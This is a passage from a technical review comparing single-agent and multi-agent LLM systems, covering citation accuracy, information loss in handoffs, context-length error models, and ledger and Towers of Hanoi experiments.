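| IRCoT | Single agent | 40.0% | 75.2% |
| STORM | Several agents | 36.9% | 38.6% |
| WebWeaver | Several agents | 32.7% | 88.4% |
| EDR | Several agents | 23.7% | 34.8% |
| StackPlanner | Several agents | 26.5% | 50.4% |
| ScaffoldAgent (the researchers' own) | Several agents | 54.3% | 62.2% |

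Neither arrangement is consistently better. IRCoT cites more accurately than most of the divided systems with either model, while ReAct does badly with both. The ranking also depends on the measure. EDR has the lowest accuracy in the table with Qwen, but on another benchmark it scored highest for supporting its claims.

What the writing agent can read seems to matter more. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes a system in which one agent saves web sources and notes as files and another writes the report from those files. With GPT-5, this system's citation accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 34.7% for LangChain's open-source system using the same model. LangChain's system compresses its findings before an agent writes the report. The two systems differ in many other ways, but the result is consistent with the argument for giving the writing agent raw snippets.

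EDR, an open-source system from Salesforce that divides research among several agents, invented relatively few claims but often cited the wrong source. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside five commercial systems on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. EDR invented 10.6% of its claims, the second-lowest rate. For another 21.4%, it had retrieved a document that supported the claim but cited a different one, compared with 7.5% to 12.6% for the other systems. The commercial systems' designs are not public, so this doesn't show that having several agents caused the difference.

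Two studies changed how the work was divided among agents within one system, but measured only report quality. In *FS-Researcher*, the quality score fell from 52.8 to 42.4 when one agent did both the research and the writing. The comparison was unequal because the single agent was limited to three sessions, while the separate writer had no limit.

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) makes a fairer comparison between one researcher writing a whole report and several researchers each researching and writing one section. Both versions followed the same plan, and the single researcher could use as many tool calls as the others combined. The divided version scored 48.7 against 45.6 on a test that mainly checks whether reports contain required facts and inferences, and 79.1 against 78.5 on another. In the divided version, each researcher writes from its own evidence,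 so no agent has to write from another's notes. The advantage is small, and the team did not finish checking whether sources supported the claims.

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did measure citations, but they separated revision from writing instead of dividing the research. They asked two systems to add a missing point to their reports. Each system either revised its own report or handed it to a separate agent with web search.

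| System | Who revised the report | Earlier points lost or weakened | Change in supported share of cited claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | The same system | 29.6% | −22.2 points |
| OpenAI Deep Research | A separate agent | 10.7% | −30.4 points |
| DR Tulu | The same system | 25.6% | −4.1 points |
| DR Tulu | A separate agent | 9.5% | −8.4 points |

The separate agent preserved more of the content but damaged the citations more. It also used a different model, which could explain either effect. For requests about formatting alone, it damaged the citations slightly less than the original systems did.

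## Can dividing a task add information, or only lose it?

Information theory gives a general reason to prefer original sources, such as the raw snippets that Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it was made from, so dividing a task can add information only if it brings in evidence that a single agent would not have had. But the theory assumes that agents make full use of whatever they read, which real agents don't do.

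### What a summary can contain

Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* all the available material and *M* a summary written from *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. By the data processing inequality,

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

as long as the summary's writer had no source of information about the answer other than *C*.

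Suppose the client only wants to know whether the blood-pressure drug damages the liver, and yes and no are equally likely at the start, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If the ten documents settle the question, *I*(*Y*; *C*) is 1 bit. If a worker's one-word summary is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, *I*(*Y*; *M*) is only 0.53 bits. The orchestrator can't recover the other 0.47 bits from the summary, however well it reasons.

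Tran and Kiela use this to compare a single agent with a team. A single agent that has the documents could always write the same summary and answer from it alone, exactly as the team would. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the team's.

Losing information doesn't always lead to false statements. An ideal agent with only the one-word summary would report a 90% chance of liver damage, which accurately describes what it knows. The report becomes false if the agent writes a plain "yes" and the answer is no. The inequality limits how much a report can get right, but the missing information may result in an omission, a stated doubt or a false claim.

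### New evidence and old evidence

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove a more general result in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They model a network of agents that read shared material, pass messages forward and then make a decision. Without new outside evidence, no such network can beat an ideal central decision maker with the same information.

They also give a formula for the loss when agents state probabilities and the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer:

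loss = *I*(*Y*; *H* | *M*)

Here *H* is everything the central decision maker can see (not entropy, as it was earlier), and *M* is what reaches the last agent. The loss is how much more information about the answer a reader of the summary would gain by reading the originals. In the liver example it is 0.47 bits. A short summary can have no loss if it leaves out only what is irrelevant to the question. Leaving the statin out of the summary loses nothing if the client wants to know how many patients had liver damage, but it loses a great deal if the client wants to know whether the drug caused it.

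The result depends on what counts as new evidence. A checker that looks up a figure in a database adds new evidence, but a critic that rereads the orchestrator's draft does not. Workers that search the web can also add new evidence, though a single agent with the same search tool could have found it. The theorem compares systems with equal information, so it does not apply when comparing a team that read fifty pages with a single agent that read ten.

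Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the corresponding result for conversation, that agents who all start with the same evidence can't add information about the answer by writing to one another. If each agent holds different evidence, pooling it can help, but the agents may not be able to tell which parts matter. Suppose three agents each see one switch, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of switches are on. Any two observations together give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

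Agents are often bad at this kind of pooling. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* tested 15 models on 65 tasks that split the relevant facts among group members. The groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. In a similar test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, debating agents scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

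An orchestrator that can reopen the sources can recover some of the lost information, which changes what a good summary should contain. In one of Ao and colleagues' examples, a worker can send only ten bits. It can report either which of ten named service providers are available or which of 1,024 places has the one backup provider. Each named provider is requested more often than the backup, so reporting availability lets the orchestrator answer the most requests correctly without checking the sources. But it may then need 1,023 checks to find the backup. If the worker reports the backup's location instead, any request needs at most one check. By the same reasoning, a worker on the drug report might do better to note which appendix contains the liver data than to repeat a figure from the abstract.

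### Equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Four models answered two sets of questions alone and in five multi-agent arrangements, all with the same limit on thinking tokens. The table shows average accuracy across the models and question sets.

| Arrangement | Type | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
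| Single agent | – | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Steps in sequence | Divided | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | Divided | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | Mostly replicated | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | Replicated | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | Replicated | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent clearly scored higher on average. At 10,000, the replicated arrangements scored almost as well as the single agent, but the divided ones still scored about three to four points lower. That fits the theory, because agents that see the whole question depend less on one another's messages. The gap varied widely, and the sequential team trailed by 9 points with DeepSeek on one set of questions but by only 0.1 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other.

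The single agent generally used less of the token limit than the teams did, so extra thinking can't explain its lead. The sequential team tended to explore more possibilities and lose track of the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer, but its final answer did not. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72. These tests score short answers as right or wrong, so they don't separate false answers from missing ones.

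Tran and Kiela then corrupted the text that Qwen3-30B had to read. When they masked tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent did better than the sequential team at 30% corruption but worse at 70%. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences produced no reversal. Both systems apparently read the same corrupted text, so the team must have made better use of what was left, since it had no extra information. Real documents are rarely 70% nonsense, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but not that ordinary long documents cause one.

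### Does the advantage of a team grow with the length of the task?

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the others. They prove that a team's relative advantage grows with a task's depth *d*, the number of consecutive steps, and with its width, the number of separate skills each step requires. Suppose a single agent completes a step with probability *s*. In the team, *N* agents attempt each step, and another agent picks the correct answer with probability *r* if at least one of them has it. The chances of completing the task are

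single agent: *s*^*d*

team: [*r*(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)]^*d*

The paper's printed definition applies *r* only once, but its proofs apply it at every step, as Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*.

If *s* is 90%, *N* is 3 and *r* is 95%, the single agent completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and the team 59%. With 20 steps, the figures are 12% and 35%. The team's relative advantage grows without limit as steps are added, but its own success rate keeps falling. With 100 steps, the team is about 200 times as likely to succeed as the single agent, but succeeds only 0.5% of the time.

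The theorem also assumes that the team is better at each step. In this example, that requires *r* to be above 90.1%. If *r* is 88%, the team completes the ten-step task only 28% of the time, and its relative disadvantage grows with every further step, just as its advantage would if it were better at each step.

All of the gain in this formula comes from making extra calls and choosing among the results. The agents' answers are independent, so the messages between them contribute nothing. One model that answered each step three times, and selected among the answers in the same way, would have the same chance of success. The theorem is also about replication, because several agents attempt every step.

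Tang and colleagues tested the prediction on 900 mathematics problems and 2,500 writing tasks, using debates among three to five agents, with another agent writing the final answer. The team's advantage over a single agent grew with both depth and width, but more with depth. On the writing tasks, the team and the single agent wrote about equally well, but the single agent broke the rules more often, for example by leaving out required keywords, and had no second attempt in which to notice the omission.

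A fair comparison would give the single model many more attempts. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a two-round debate among five agents uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, if prompts and answers are equally long. In his audit of nine studies, a team beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Extra attempts also have limits. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) concludes that gains depend on how many effectively different sources of evidence the agents provide, so adding more copies of one model soon stops helping.

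Several agents can have a computational advantage over one even if they have no extra information. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that working in parallel reduces the number of consecutive steps for some tasks but not for others. For some tasks where it doesn't, a team can still handle more text than one agent could, but the agents must communicate a great deal. This case is more relevant to a research report that draws on many long documents.

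Anchan and Sen observe that the theories on both sides leave out the effect of context load. Tang and colleagues, Ao and colleagues, and Tran and Kiela in their basic argument all assume that a single agent works as well with a full context as with an almost empty one. People usually divide a task to reduce context load, so a useful model has to include its effect.

### How many findings reach the final answer?

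*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models context load and still concludes that division loses findings. A finding might be a fact from a web page or a test result. The model counts how many findings reach the final answer, so it measures omission.

An agent that receives *b* items keeps each one with probability *Cb*^(−δ). *C* is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and δ determines how quickly that chance falls as more items arrive. A single agent that receives all *N* findings therefore keeps

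*N* × *CN*^(−δ) = *CN*^(1−δ)

Now divide the findings equally among √*N* workers, who each report to an orchestrator. Every finding has to survive twice, each time among √*N* items, so the number that reach the end is

*N* × (*CN*^(−δ/2))² = *C*²*N*^(1−δ)

The two smaller crowding penalties multiply to the same total as the single agent's one large penalty. The workers' lighter load therefore gains nothing overall, while the loss from *C* occurs twice. Workers can also misunderstand their briefs. If μ is the probability that a brief succeeds, then with *k* levels of agents

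surviving findings = *C*^*k* μ^(*k*−1) *N*^(1−δ)

A single agent counts as one level, and an orchestrator with workers counts as two. He estimates *C* at 0.571, μ at 0.939 and δ at 0.34. At those values, about 11.9 of 100 findings survive with one level, 6.4 with two and 3.4 with three.

### Where the three constants come from

The value of δ comes from logs of 600 runs of a research agent that searched the web and chose pages to read. For each of 98,768 search results, He recorded how many results were already in the agent's context and whether the agent ever used the new one. Results that arrive late have fewer opportunities to be used, so He compared only results with a similar number of opportunities left. Among those with 6 to 12 left, the agent used 11.5% of results that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 others, and 3.0% of results that arrived when it held more than 250. Across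 all the groups, each doubling of the number of results already in the context lowered the chance of use by about a fifth.

For *C*, He used the 550 searches in these logs that returned exactly one result. In 57.1% of them, the agent's next message mentioned the result's address or distinctive words from its title. This is a poor substitute for measuring a handoff. The result was still in the agent's context after that message, so the agent could return to it later, whereas an orchestrator never sees what a worker leaves out. Some of the results were probably irrelevant too, and He acknowledges that the measure counts an item as lost even if the agent had no use for it.

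To estimate μ, He used MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems, labelled with 14 kinds of failure. One group of labels covers misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting from the task. At least one of these labels appears in 53.3% of the logs. The labels apply to whole runs, so He counted the handoffs in the 1,012 usable logs and estimated the failure rate per handoff that would best explain the pattern of labels. The estimate was 6.1%, or about one handoff in 16.

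He gave each system its own baseline and checked whether its runs with more handoffs failed more often. Comparing the systems directly would have been misleading, because MetaGPT's runs usually had 4 handoffs and Magentic's had 17, yet about 60% of the runs failed in both. Runs with more handoffs clearly failed more often in Magentic, which provides most of the evidence. This pattern probably overstates the loss, because a run that is going wrong tends to produce more handoffs, and because a worker that misunderstands its brief may still return something useful.

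The result for 100 findings depends heavily on how much agents keep from small batches. Under the formula, an agent given ten items keeps 26% of them, but He's agents mentioned 35.4% of the results when a search returned ten. Using that figure at both levels raises the number of surviving findings from 6.4 to 11.8, about the same as the 11.9 the formula gives for a single agent. Zeng's strong model, told to pass on everything, lost almost nothing. If agents kept 97% of a batch of ten, two levels would deliver about 88 of the 100 findings. A single agent with such instructions might also keep far more than 11.9, but nobody has tested the two arrangements on the same material.

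He recognises an exception when agents lose almost nothing up to a certain batch size. A designer should then make batches that large and no larger. Otherwise, adding levels always loses findings.

### Does a divided system keep errors out?

He argues that division has a compensating benefit. An error in a worker's context usually disappears when the worker finishes, whereas an error in the orchestrator's context stays until the end of the task. If each item that enters a context is wrong with probability ε, the chance that none of *m* items is wrong is (1 − ε)^*m*. With 100 findings, *m* is 100 for a single agent but only 10 for an orchestrator that receives ten workers' summaries. If ε is 2%, dividing the task raises the chance of an error-free context from 13% to 82%.

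This assumes that a worker's summary is no more likely to be wrong than one raw item, even though a summary contains several findings and any of them could be false. He's formula implies that each worker passes on about 2.6 of its ten findings, so the orchestrator receives about 26 in total. The table shows what happens if each of these findings can be wrong.

| Assumption | Single agent | Orchestrator with ten workers |
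|---|---|---|
| A summary is as likely to be wrong as one raw item | 13% | 82% |
| Each finding in a summary is wrong 2% of the time | 13% | 59% |
| Workers also spoil 2% of the findings they pass on | 13% | 35% |

The orchestrator's context is still more likely to be free of errors in every row, but mainly because fewer findings reach it. In the second row, the same share of findings is false in both systems. If the final answers follow the same pattern, the single agent reports 11.9 findings on average, of which 0.24 are false, and the divided system reports 6.4, of which 0.13 are false. Both have a hallucination rate of 2%, so the divided system reports fewer false findings only because it reports fewer findings. If the workers also corrupt 2% of the findings they pass on, the divided system reports 0.25 false findings among its 6.4, about as many as the single agent reports among its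 11.9.

The benefit disappears if each summary has an 18% chance of containing an error, because ten such summaries are as likely to contain an error as 100 raw items with a 2% error rate. Some real systems probably have a summary error rate well above 18%. More than half of the sampled sentences in the notes by AI-Q's researchers were hallucinations, so a note of several sentences would nearly always contain one. Errors in summaries also tend to survive later handoffs, as Zeng's experiment with a false name showed.

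He has reservations about this part of the model, mainly that it treats one error as a complete failure. A report with one wrong date among 50 correct facts is still useful, so the number and importance of the errors matter more than whether there are any. The model also applies the same *C* at every level, although a worker's report differs in kind from a search result. It assumes that findings survive independently, while real summaries often drop related findings together. The research logs all come from one agent design, so other agents may have quite different constants.

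### Cost, and what deployed agents do

In He's model, dividing a task can still produce more findings because it makes collecting them cheaper. An agent processes its context again at every step, so its costs grow faster than the amount it reads. In logs of 6,567 coding sessions, total input tokens grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.39. He estimates that two levels deliver more findings than one for the same money once the budget would let a single agent collect about 403 findings. On a smaller budget, the single agent delivers more. The divided system still loses a larger share of what it finds, but it starts with more evidence. Ao and colleagues' theorem allows this kind of gain because new information enters from outside.

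If agents divided their work to relieve a crowded context, they would delegate more as the context filled. A test of this used 743,819 tool calls from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Of the 7,244 sessions that used any tools, 7.8% ever started a sub-agent, and nearly three-quarters of the steps that started any started only one.

Simple comparisons gave contradictory answers about what prompts delegation. Sessions with more tool calls were more likely to include a sub-agent, but those totals included the sub-agents' own calls. Counting only the calls before the first delegation reversed the result, because a session that delegated at its third step then counted as short. The analysis therefore calculated the chance of a first delegation at each step, using only what had happened before it and allowing for how long the session had lasted. Doubling the amount of text from tools multiplied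 the odds of delegating by 0.969 (95% interval 0.954 to 0.985), a slight decrease.

The agents tended to delegate near the beginning, before much text had accumulated. Sessions that went a long time without delegating may be ones that never needed to, which would partly hide any tendency to delegate more as the context fills. The result is therefore evidence against a strong tendency, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one.

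## When does a fresh agent make fewer errors than one with a long history?

The best argument for dividing a task is that each new agent starts with little to read. The He model included context load but counted only the findings that agents lose. A crowded context can also cause an agent to make errors, and the agent's earlier errors can make further ones more likely. If the error rate rises fast enough, starting a new agent from an imperfect summary is better than continuing with the full history.

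### Accuracy falls as the context fills

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length itself causes errors. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and inserted irrelevant text between the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end. In separate runs, they asked the models to copy out the facts and the question exactly. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts.

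Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank spaces, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. In one example, a model had to add 46 to a number *x*₂ after 25,000 spaces. It correctly worked out that *x*₂ was 100, then wrote three lines later that it did not have the value of *x*₂.

The effect varied widely. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge, while a Gemini model gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. These models are all old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. One simple remedy is for a model to hand off to itself. GPT-4o's score on another long-context test rose by up to 4% when it first copied out the relevant facts and then answered with those facts placed directly before the question.

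### Mistakes invite more mistakes

Length only partly explains why agents with long histories make more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

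To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 even when the history had no errors, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Errors in the history lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a history without errors but still got worse after one with errors. The researchers suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so after many errors they are likely to make another.

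Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. A history of nothing but wrong answers barely changed the accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100. The system removes their earlier reasoning from the context, so each turn may already be partly a fresh start. Most current agents also reason before they act, so this argument for fresh agents has probably weakened since 2025.

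Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped. But keeping a running total is an unusually easy case, because the model needs only the latest total from its earlier turns. An agent writing the drug report would need more than its last few notes.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen compare two sources of error. The attention tax is the extra error an agent makes because its history has grown longer than a fresh agent's. The handoff tax is the extra error an agent makes because it has a summary instead of the full history. A single agent's attention tax grows as its history gets longer, while a divided system incurs a handoff tax at every boundary between agents.

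To add these costs up, they convert each step's probability of failure, ε, into a log-loss:

*g* = −ln(1 − ε)

Adding log-losses is the same as multiplying probabilities of success, so a task with a total log-loss of *G* succeeds with probability *e*^(−*G*). This assumes that steps fail independently and that one failed step ruins the task.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for the next agent takes 300. A step with *c* tokens in the context has a log-loss of 0.002 + 0.000005*c*. The handoff tax is 0.02, or roughly an extra 2% chance of failure. They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

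At step *t*, the single agent has 1,000 + 400*t* tokens in its context, so its log-loss is 0.007 + 0.002*t*. Over *L* steps, that adds up to

single agent: 0.008*L* + 0.001*L*²

Now suppose that every transaction has its own agent. The first agent has no summary, so its load is 1,400 tokens and its log-loss is 0.009. Each later agent has 1,700 tokens, which gives a log-loss of 0.0105, and pays 0.02 for the handoff. The total is

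divided system: 0.009 + 0.0305(*L* − 1)

Subtracting the second total from the first gives

0.001(*L* − 1)(*L* − 21.5)

which is positive when *L* is greater than 21.5. The single agent is therefore better for ledgers of up to 21 transactions and the divided system for 22 or more, which is also the answer that Anchan and Sen get from their general formula. From the twelfth transaction onwards, each further step costs the single agent more than it costs the divided system. It takes until the 22nd to use up the lead that the single agent built during the first eleven.

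One transaction per agent is more division than this ledger needs. If each agent handles *m* transactions, the handoff tax *h* works out at *h*/*m* per step. The agent's own history adds about *am*/2 per step, where *a* is the extra log-loss from one more transaction in the context (here 0.002). The sum of the two is smallest when

*m* = √(2*h*/*a*)

which is about 4.5 for this ledger. The table shows the probability of getting every transaction right.

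| Transactions | Single agent | One per agent | Five per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

For a report, the average error rate matters more than the chance of a perfect result, and division lowers it here too. With 50 transactions, the single agent gets about 6% wrong, while agents given five each get about 2% wrong.

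A fresh agent has an advantage only if accuracy falls as the context fills. If it doesn't, dividing the ledger only adds handoff errors, and the single agent makes fewer errors at every length, as the theorems of Tran and Kiela and of Ao and colleagues would suggest. If accuracy falls a little and then levels off, a handoff after every step may never prevent more errors than it adds, while a handoff after every few steps still does, because each one allows several steps with a shorter context.

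The calculation doesn't require a second agent, because a single agent that compacts its history at the same points incurs exactly the same penalties. The model is about when to start with a clean context, which fits Liu's finding that changing the agent caused little loss by itself.

### Testing the model on ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran the comparison with one model, gpt-oss-20b, on program-generated ledgers. After each transaction, the agent reported the new balance. Some transactions reversed an earlier payment or released money held earlier, but referred to the earlier transaction only by number, so the agent had to recover an amount from up to twelve steps back. A wrong balance is a false statement, so this test measures truthfulness more directly than most.

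The single agent worked through each ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens containing the balance, any money still on hold and the last twelve transactions. Each step had the same token limit in both systems, and the notes did not count toward it.

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in the context to 71% with more than 36,000. In a pilot study that used arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant text, the same model's error rate rose only from 5.5% with no padding to 6.0% with 63,000 tokens of padding. Using a long history seems to be much harder than ignoring one, although the two tests differed in other ways, and the ledger figures also include the effect of earlier mistakes on later ones.

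In the pilot, however, the padding did make the model more likely to miss a formatting instruction. The prompt asked for the answer on a separate line in a fixed form, and the share of responses without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Nearly all of those responses still contained the right number. In a research report, an agent could similarly forget an instruction to cite every claim.

To measure the handoff tax, the researchers took ledgers that an agent had worked on for twelve transactions. They ran the next five transactions twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh agent that had only a note. They left out percentage fees because a wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The agent with the full history got 5.2% of the transactions wrong, compared with 2.0% for the fresh agent.

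So the fresh agent did better overall, but its lighter load should have helped slightly more than it did. The handoff tax is this shortfall plus a small allowance for notes that fail to pass on the balance. Anchan and Sen estimate the tax at 0.036 per handoff, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it may have been zero.

They calculated from the error curve and the handoff tax that the divided system should overtake the single agent at 10 transactions. They also calculated how many of 100 ledgers each system should complete successfully at each of three greater lengths. Success in the first four columns means that every transaction other than a fee was right and every note passed on the balance unchanged.

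| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed | Final balance right, single agent | Final balance right, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The divided system did better at every length, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. This accuracy means less for the longest ledgers, where any prediction between 2% and 20% would have been that close. Only the predictions for the divided system are a separate test, because the error curve used to predict the single agent's results came from those same results. The researchers also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished.

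The experiment did not test the ledger length at which division is predicted to begin helping, because its shortest ledgers had 20 transactions. The uncertainty around that prediction runs from 6 to 27 transactions, so the experiment shows that division helps on long ledgers but not where the benefit begins.

The extra notes don't seem to explain the result. On the longest ledgers, the two systems wrote about the same amount of text, and the single agent read ten times as much because it reread its history at every step. On the shortest ledgers, though, the divided system wrote twice as much. The single agent sometimes failed because it ran out of tokens mid-step, but the divided system also did better on the ledgers where neither ran out.

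A more important reservation is that the researchers knew what the notes had to contain. No transaction could refer back more than twelve steps, and the researchers asked for notes on the last twelve. Liu's agents had to write notes before they understood the game, and they did worse than the single agent. Also, with a model whose error rate rises more slowly as the ledger grows, fresh agents would start making fewer errors only on longer ledgers. The model tested here, gpt-oss-20b, is small and ran with little reasoning.

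### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models rarely got beyond five or six discs, which take 31 or 63 moves.

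The system divided the puzzle into single moves and had several agents, all copies of gpt-4.1-mini, propose each one. Each agent worked on only one move. It received the position of every disc, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and it returned its proposed move and the new positions. The system accepted a proposal once it was *k* votes ahead of every other.

Suppose that a vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. For the right answer to finish *k* votes ahead, there must be some number *n* of wrong votes and *n* + *k* right ones. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability

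*p*^(*n*+*k*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

If every vote in the sequence were the other way round, the wrong answer would win, with probability

*p*^*n*(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*k*)

The first probability is always (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times the second, whatever *n* is and whatever order the votes come in. Every winning sequence for the right answer has such a mirror image, so the overall chances of a right and a wrong result are in the same ratio. One of the answers eventually wins, so the right one wins with probability

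*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

When *p* is 0.99, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and a lead of *k* votes has odds of 99^*k* to 1.

| Lead required | Odds in favour of the right move | Wrong moves expected in a million | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 102 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.03 | 35.7% |
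| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.01 | 99.0% |

With a lead of three, the odds against a mistake are close to a million to one, so a million moves will contain about one mistake. Raising the required lead to four makes mistakes 99 times rarer, while the average number of votes per move rises only from 3.1 to 4.1.

The real system solved the puzzle with a lead of three. That was enough because gpt-4.1-mini usually made about one mistake per thousand moves, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution.

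The formula also assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently, which was not always true. On one move, several copies mistook the bottom disc of a stack for the top one, and the system needed 18 votes to reach the right answer. If a mistake is more common than the right answer, requiring a larger lead makes the mistake more likely to win. To reduce shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of repairing them. Both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

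Voting would have helped little if the handoffs had lost information. Anchan and Sen point out that the handoff tax has to be about one in a million or lower over a million steps. The agents met that requirement because each one passed on the complete position of the discs, which fits in a few dozen numbers, and later moves depend only on that position and the previous move.

Meyerson and colleagues call the result a multi-agent advantage. But if the benefit comes from clean contexts, a program could get the same result with one model by asking it for each move several times and clearing its context after every answer. The puzzle also tests only careful execution, since the agents received the strategy in advance and an ordinary program can solve it without a language model.

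### Why the vote would not work on a report

Two votes count as agreeing only if they match exactly. A move is three numbers, so two copies that choose the same move give identical answers. Two correct paragraphs about liver damage will almost never be identical, so no paragraph would get more votes than the others. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model might wrongly group "liver damage in about 2% of patients" with "the drug causes liver damage in about 2% of patients". The causal claim would then pass the vote along with the accurate one.

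Longer answers are less likely to match, even in the puzzle. If each agent made several moves, the copies' votes would count together only if they agreed on every move. With *p* at 0.99 and the same lead, the researchers' cost formula implies that voting would cost 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per agent as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

Parts of a report do have short, exact answers. Several agents could read the third document and vote on how many of the 212 patients had liver damage. But if nobody asks whether the patients took other drugs, all the agents can agree on the 4 cases and the report will still leave out the statin. And if the document is misleading, it will probably mislead them all in the same way.

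### An expert's division and six automatic ones

The experiment closest to extracting facts from documents uses tables of share prices. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, generated 588 problems, each with a month of prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The question is which investor could first, or last, have reached a given profit. Answering requires finding each investor's trades, looking up the prices, calculating a target price and checking which days met it.

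The researchers designed by hand a system that divides this task among several agents. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, an extractor agent then finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator agent uses only those extracts. An ordinary program passes the work between agents and compares the investors at the end. The baseline was a vote among five answers from a single model. The researchers also tested six frameworks that design or select an arrangement of agents automatically.

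| System | Accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy with GPT-5 | Cost with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, five votes | 26.1% | 57.0% | $478 |
| Expert's division | 36.1% | 96.5% | $555 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 25.3% | 63.0% | $910 |
| DyLAN | 32.7% | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| AFlow | 20.3% | 56.9% | $901 |
| MaAS | 23.4% | 54.5% | $795 |
| MAS-Zero | 15.8% | 33.8% | $9,239 |
| ADAS | 23.6% | 20.2% | $427 |

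The expert's division cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 43.0% to 3.5% and cost about 16% more. This is the largest gain in this field from division over a capable single model at a similar cost, but division was not the only change. The program handled the coordination and the final comparison, so the agents could not make mistakes in either. The expert also supplied the method, whereas the single model had to work it out from the question.

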